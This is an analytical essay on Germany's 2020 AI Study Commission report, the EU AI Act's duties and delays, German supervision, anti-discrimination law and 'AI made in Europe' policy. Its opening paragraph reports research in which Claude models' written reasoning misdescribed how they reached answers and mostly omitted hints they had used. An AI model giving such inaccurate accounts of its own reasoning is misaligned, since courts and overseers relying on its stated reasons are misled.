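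Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer appeared after the commission had finished its work. This text resembles the reasons a court expects, but it may not describe how the model produced the answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It estimated the sum and worked out the last digit on parallel paths, but when asked, it described the school method of carrying the one. In another Anthropic experiment that spring, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints planted in the questions, its written reasoning mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. Language models can also state false things. A 2025 paper on AI by the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, has one chapter on this problem and another on bias.

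A defender of machines can fairly reply that officials also find reasons after they have made up their minds, and that a court reads the file and cannot look into anyone's head. One can even run a machine a thousand times with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name, which nobody can do with an official. Such a test shows whether that detail mattered, but it does not produce the weighing that the court has to review.

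The commission's conclusion therefore still holds for large neural networks that decide discretionary cases alone. It is weaker when a machine drafts reasons and an official checks them, rewrites them where necessary and takes responsibility, though this arrangement depends on how carefully the official checks.

### What people should be told

The commission wanted possible requirements for transparency and traceability to increase with how critical a system is in its particular use (p. 64). A program that sorts incoming post needs less explanation than one that helps decide on a disability pension.

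The commission wanted citizens to learn when an authority or company is using AI, depending on how critical the context is. People affected by an AI-based decision should receive enough information to exercise their rights and challenge the decision. For chatbots, the commission recommended simple labels and plain language (p. 93). For critical state systems, it wanted information on the underlying data, the kind and quality of the input, and the criteria for judging quality (pp. 199 and 205).

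These are modest demands, but companies did not always meet them. Kolleck and Orwat cite press reports that Airbnb used a learning system to search the web for signs of undesirable customers. According to these reports, the people it excluded, mainly sex workers, did not learn that a machine had assessed them or what it had found, so they could not challenge the assessment.

### The dispute over five risk classes

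Members agreed that duties should depend on risk, but not on how to determine that risk. The government's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five risk classes in October 2019. Systems with little or no potential for harm, such as the program in a drinks machine, would face no special rules. Those in the second class would face transparency duties and checks, and those in the third could require approval before use. Authorities might continuously supervise systems in the fourth class, which had serious potential for harm, and the state would ban those in the fifth, where the potential harm was untenable, wholly or in part.

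Industry associations objected that such a general scheme would put harmless software under suspicion and slow innovation. The same image recognition can sort tomatoes or job applicants, so they wanted rules for particular uses, preferably within each sector's existing law. According to the executive summary, general classification in advance was "controversial" in the Study Commission. In its recommendations on page 64, the commission leaned towards industry's position, warning against blanket suspicion and calling for requirements to be limited to high-risk applications. It also wanted existing sectoral authorities to do most of the supervision.

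The objection was partly unfair to the Data Ethics Commission, whose classes took into account how a system is used. Classifying in advance also helps companies, which need to know their duties before they build a product. Industry had a stronger case about the borders between the classes, which the proposal left to lawmakers. The project group on government wanted a risk classification for every state system based on machine learning (pp. 190–191), so the Bundestag's commission accepted a method for authorities that it would not prescribe for everyone.

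The AI Act settled the matter with a compromise that bans some practices, imposes most duties on high-risk systems, sets transparency requirements for certain other systems and leaves the rest largely unregulated. An annex lists high-risk uses in advance, including hiring, education and access to social benefits. But a listed system can fall outside the category if it performs only a narrow preparatory task and does not profile people.

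### The AI Act's duties and their delay

Developers of high-risk systems must use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must check the data for bias. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. This makes it easier to compare groups, which is difficult without knowing who belongs to them.

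The Act also requires that people can oversee such a system, override its results and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It does not expressly require an authority to compare the final human decisions between groups, and so falls short of what the commission had asked for on this point. In the constructed example, a system could meet the rules on data and oversight while group B still received 90 refusals.

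Under Article 86, people can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly harms them if it relied on a listed high-risk system, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The user of the system, for instance an employer, must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article covers decisions that a person makes with a machine's help, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often don't cover. It also partly avoids the black-box problem, because the employer has to explain the decision but not every calculation inside the model.

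The German government's bill to implement the Act still gave 2 August 2026 as its general start date. But in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that these rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter but depends on the delayed classification of high-risk systems, so people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either. The duty to tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, still applies from August 2026.

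### Who enforces the rules in Germany

Germany named its supervisory authorities almost a year after the August 2025 deadline. The implementing law, KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecommunications, the main authority, while the financial regulator and the states' media authorities supervise AI in their own fields. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls this a hybrid approach, and it is close to the sectoral supervision the commission recommended. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel, one of the twelve dissenters of 2020, welcomed the clarity about who is responsible for what.

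Supervision of the state is more complicated. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, assigns supervision of high-risk systems for policing, migration and the courts to an independent chamber. Its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur, who may not take instructions in this role and must report to the Bundestag every year. The federal states choose the supervisors for their own authorities, which run most tax offices and much of the social administration.

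The rule for federal finance authorities is weaker. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that one of them has broken the AI Act in tax matters, it may intervene only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two do not agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case, and so supervises authorities in its own area of responsibility. German law expressly allows tax decisions without an official's involvement, which makes the exception hard to justify.

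People can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards complaints where necessary and tells complainants who is responsible, so they do not have to work this out themselves. A complaint does not reverse a refused benefit, however, and the applicant has to contest that decision separately.

### Reforming the Equal Treatment Act

The commission stressed that AI does not operate outside the law, and it listed the General Equal Treatment Act among the statutes that already apply (p. 65). The act forbids employers, landlords and many businesses to discriminate, whether or not they use a machine. State authorities acting in their official role are bound mainly by the constitution's guarantee of equality. Under the act, claimants must first prove facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show that there was none. Rejected applicants who cannot see how a system treated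 others will rarely have such facts.

Claimants also have only two months to assert their rights, which a 2026 ministry draft would extend to four. In April, the civil rights organisation GFF (2026) called four months far from sufficient, because people need time to recognise discrimination, come to terms with it and find out about their options. This is a particular problem with AI, because two more months would not help applicants who do not know that software screened them out.

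In a 2023 legal opinion for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Emanuel Towfigh had gone further. They proposed expressly including automated decision systems in the act, requiring those who use them to disclose information, and letting associations sue. These changes would do more for a rejected applicant than a longer deadline, because they would help produce the evidence.

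Even a reformed act would not cover some unequal treatment. *Objektive Künstliche Intelligenz als Mythos* (2026), an article on gaps in the legal protection against algorithmic discrimination, discusses AI-generated depictions that favour privileged groups unless the user strongly prompts for something else. An image generator that draws every doctor as a white man does not deny anyone a job or a flat, so there is no individual decision to contest.

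## Human-centred AI and "AI made in Europe"

The commission called its guiding model human-centred AI. In the Bundestag's executive summary, it wrote that AI applications should above all serve human well-being and dignity and benefit society. They should also preserve, and if possible strengthen, people's freedom to decide and their control over how they live and act. The commission expected such systems to win people's trust, and hoped this trust would give Europe a competitive advantage.

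The description does not settle what happens when these aims conflict. For example, a warehouse might install software that tells workers which shelf to go to next. Customers would get their parcels sooner and workers would walk less, but the workers would no longer choose their own routes. Somebody would have to weigh the gain in well-being against the loss of control, and in Germany that would partly be up to the works council.

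### The ethics chapter

Chapter 6 (pp. 79–86), from which Schröder and Röspel reprint long passages, gives two main reasons why AI needs ethics. One is that machines are taking over more of what people do, but only humans can bear responsibility. The other is that technology carries the values of its makers. For learning systems, the commission thought the people who train them mattered even more than the programmers of the algorithm.

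The commission singled out eight principles as especially important (pp. 82–85). It also cited a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that counted how many mentioned each principle. The table matches each of the commission's principles to the closest category in the review.

| Principle | What the commission included | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Freedom to decide, no manipulation | 34 |
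| Being human | How people deal with machines and see themselves | No close match |
| Trust | Confidence, optimism, criticism, cohesion | 28 |
| Common good | Prosperity, benefits, interests | 41 |
| Responsibility | Doing good, actors, cooperation | 60 |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, openness | 73 |
| Justice | Participation, distribution, merit | 68 |
| Freedom from discrimination | Equal rights, fairness | 68 (same category as justice) |

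The eight do not include privacy (47 documents) or avoiding harm (60), although the commission had named personal rights and safety in a broader list on page 81. Dignity, which is central to the commission's idea of human-centred AI, appeared in only 13 documents.

The ranking is less informative than it looks. The category of justice and fairness covers 17 terms, from inclusion to legal remedies, while trust and dignity consist of one word each, so a document was more likely to count towards justice. A company can also mention transparency in a brochure without disclosing anything. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who carried out the review, found that the same principle meant considerably different things in different documents.

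About a quarter of the documents came from the United States, more than from any other country, so transparency and fairness can hardly be called distinctively European. It is more plausible to call dignity distinctively European, because both the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights begin with it.

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines in April 2019, which the commission's project group on business welcomed as an important signal (p. 119). The guidelines overlap heavily with the eight principles but also require technical robustness and privacy. The expert group considered a system trustworthy if it met all the requirements, whereas the commission listed trust as a separate principle. The expert group's approach is more useful to developers because they can test whether a system withstands faulty input but cannot build trust into it.

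To put the principles into practice, the commission proposed developing a professional ethics for software developers, including ethical questions in audits and certification, and creating a set of standards modelled on Germany's corporate governance code (p. 86). Companies and authorities would measure their own conduct against these standards, and the proposals would have relied mostly on voluntary compliance.

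### Where the label came from

The phrase "AI made in Europe" was about two years old when the commission used it. In its AI strategy of November 2018, the German government had announced that "AI made in Germany" should become a globally recognised seal of quality. A month later, the EU's coordinated plan referred to AI "made in Europe". The idea was already in the EU's AI strategy of April 2018, which, according to the European Commission's summary, aimed to make the EU a world-class hub for AI and ensure that AI is human-centred and trustworthy.

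Opposition parties used similar language. In a 2018 motion to the Bundestag, the Greens called for AI research and development in Europe based on European values. They rejected a "blind race" with the United States or China and described a consistent legal framework as a precondition for using AI rather than an obstacle to it.

The European Commission set out its plans for a law in a White Paper in February 2020. The CDU/CSU and SPD responded that September with the Bundestag motion *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020). They thought a trustworthy "AI made in Europe" brand could be an advantage in international competition if products had to meet defined criteria. Certification might set European suppliers apart from Chinese and American ones, and Europe could shape world standards as it had with the GDPR.

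The two parties also warned that overly detailed certification would slow innovation. They preferred to certify processes instead of products and were sceptical about a European AI agency. They wanted to add an "ecosystem" of agility, with room for experiments, to the White Paper's ecosystems of excellence and trust. They also asked that AI in principle face no higher regulatory hurdles than other technologies. This fits badly with the "AI made in Europe" brand, because a seal is only useful if some products fail to qualify for it.

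In the motion, the parties also said they wanted Germany and Europe to *remain* among the world leaders in AI, but a page later they wrote that Asian and American companies strongly dominated the field.

### Why Germany could not do it alone

The Study Commission wrote, however, that Germany had little chance of steering AI towards these aims on its own, because development depends on cooperation between research, industry and users. German research was outstanding in many areas, but the leading institutes were not very visible abroad, and pay and working conditions made it hard to attract and keep top researchers. German companies often failed to turn pilot projects into large businesses.

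The commission wanted a joint European research strategy, uniform regulation, and more cloud and network capacity. It also called for technological sovereignty, meaning enough European expertise and infrastructure to avoid depending on outside suppliers for key technologies. It saw little chance of European approaches prevailing unless Europe had its own computing power, cloud services and data pools.

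The commission contrasted Europe's data policy with those of China, which it saw as driven by state security and control, and the United States, which it saw as influenced by large platforms and the technology industry. The difference in emphasis is real, but the contrast is oversimplified. California had a data protection law by then, China adopted one in 2021, and European police forces also want data.

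### Does trust lead to success?

In its case for "AI made in Europe", the commission argues that human-centred design creates trust, trust brings acceptance, and acceptance brings economic success. This success would secure Europe's economic future and prevent AI based on different values from shaping its society.

Users cannot see how developers designed a system, so the business project group wanted a broader version of a seal that a German AI association had developed in 2019. It suggested an international scale like the energy label on household appliances (pp. 119–120). Fairness is harder to grade than a fridge's electricity use, which a laboratory can measure, because there are competing measures of fairness and a single grade would not show which one the examiners had chosen.

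People may also trust AI without good reason. In SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025), 78 per cent of respondents said they fully trusted AI, but only 40 per cent showed a high or very high level of trustworthiness, which includes explainability and strict governance. The survey is only weak evidence for this, because SAS sells software for managing AI and benefits if companies worry about the gap.

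The belief that acceptance depends on trust was widely shared in 2020. In its White Paper, the European Commission called trustworthiness a precondition for the acceptance of digital technology. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months, although it often produced false information. When the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025, two thirds said they used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Many people evidently accept a useful tool that they do not trust. Trust probably matters more to a hospital or an engineering company, which may have to answer for the system's mistakes.

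In a study for the economics ministry that the business project group cited, 75 per cent of companies said AI was not relevant to them (p. 125), so a lack of trust was perhaps not the main obstacle to companies using AI in 2020 either. Use has since grown, and by 2024 one in five companies with at least ten employees used AI, according to the Federal Statistical Office.

Acceptance creates a market for AI, but a German company that overcomes its doubts can still buy an American model. The business project group understood this better than the summary suggests. Its warning on page 119, which has held up well, was that a pioneer in ethics had little prospect of success without technical and scientific ability, robust infrastructure and business models that can grow.

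The last step depends on the claim that technology carries its makers' values, for which there is good evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, which became popular worldwide in January 2025, refused to discuss the Tiananmen massacre, and Chinese rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But the country of manufacture is only a rough guide to a product's values, since a European company can build on a Chinese or American model, and its product can inherit some of that model's behaviour.

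Europe can also defend its values through regulation, even if its own AI does not succeed in the market. The AI Act applies to foreign suppliers that sell in the EU, just as toy safety rules apply to imported toys. This works as long as suppliers want to sell there. In 2024 Apple temporarily withheld its new AI features from European customers, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms.

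### How people received the report

On the day of publication, Bitkom's president Achim Berg praised the report as a "mammoth work" and a lasting reference work, saying it gave a unique overview of AI and possible policies. Bitkom had a stake in the report because its own representative had sat on the commission.

For the trade union ver.di, Schröder compared the report with 21 of the union's demands and gave each a traffic-light rating. Fifteen were green, four yellow and two red. The red ratings went to the demands for state-funded part-time training and protection for whistleblowers. Schröder had helped to write the report and may have rated it generously. For example, the demand that machines must never give orders to people was rated green, although machines give orders to workers in the warehouse described above.

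Some members thought the commission did not take its own model of human-centred AI seriously enough. According to a footnote in the business project group's December 2019 interim summary for the Bundestag, a minority of the group held that AI as such did not deserve public funding and that the state should support only AI that serves the common good. This position follows fairly directly from human-centred AI, but it is hard to apply to basic research, whose eventual uses nobody knows.

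### The 2026 commission on competition

The governing parties agreed in 2025 to set up another expert commission, on competition and AI. Its three chairs first asked whether it was needed, given the Study Commission's 800 pages from 2020 (Podszun, Bendes et al., 2026, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*). They decided to shorten its work from the planned year to six months and concentrate on priorities. Most of the 15 members came from business. The new commission left out the effects of AI on jobs, consumers and society, which had been much of the Study Commission's subject.

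Their 20 recommendations include a state investment fund of about 300 billion euros and a commitment by public bodies to use European AI infrastructure. They wanted competition rules strictly enforced against large platforms, but they also wanted a simpler GDPR and AI Act and a moratorium on new EU digital laws. Rupprecht Podszun, a competition lawyer and one of the chairs, warned that Europe must not become merely the "world champion in regulation" while others take over the markets, according to osna.fm's *German Government Unveils KI Roadmap to Unleash Innovation and Boost Competitiveness*.

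Regulation is a poor explanation for why Europe fell behind in large models, although companies do face many rules. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Europas digitale Innovationskraft im regulatorischen Korsett* cites a count of 125 current and planned EU digital laws, while conceding that the number alone is a poor measure of the burden. OpenAI presented GPT-3 and ChatGPT years before the AI Act applied to anyone. Podszun's own introduction to the 2026 report attributes the American lead mainly to innovative companies with aggressive strategies and outstanding research, not to badly designed conditions in Germany. If that is right, simpler laws may help companies use AI but will not by themselves produce a leading European model.

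Others still see rules as an advantage. In a motion that a Bundestag committee reported on in June 2026, one party group called the AI Act a great opportunity for Germany because companies need legal certainty to invest. This argument is stronger than the one about trust, though repeated changes to the rules weaken it. The appliedAI Institute's *Wegweiser KI 2025* (2025) urged the new government to make trustworthiness central to its policy and to put it into practice.

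Europe has not caught up since. The leading models come from the United States, and the best freely available ones from China. France has a serious developer in Mistral, but Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, long Germany's main hope, stopped trying to compete with large general models in 2024. The competition commission advised against chasing the leaders in a race that depends on energy and capital. It preferred to combine German research with industrial knowledge, for instance in efficient algorithms and medicine.

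The case for "AI made in Europe" has changed as well. According to a Bundestag motion that called for European AI in response, the American government placed Anthropic's newest models under export controls in June 2026, which cut off foreign users. In 2020 the main worry had been that foreign AI would bring foreign values with it. By 2026 there was also a worry that foreign AI might become unavailable. A European supplier would help with that even if its models behaved exactly like American ones. Podszun and colleagues accordingly define digital sovereignty as the absence of one-sided dependence and do not demand that Europe make everything itself.

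The state is the most likely early customer. Menhard (2026) reports in *KI-Torschlusspanik* that AI as a driver of the economy dominated the government's Digital Summit in November 2026, and that the public administration market particularly attracted companies. The Study Commission had counted on public procurement, but it had also wanted the state to set an ethical example, so an authority that buys European AI still has to check whether the product is good for the people it affects.
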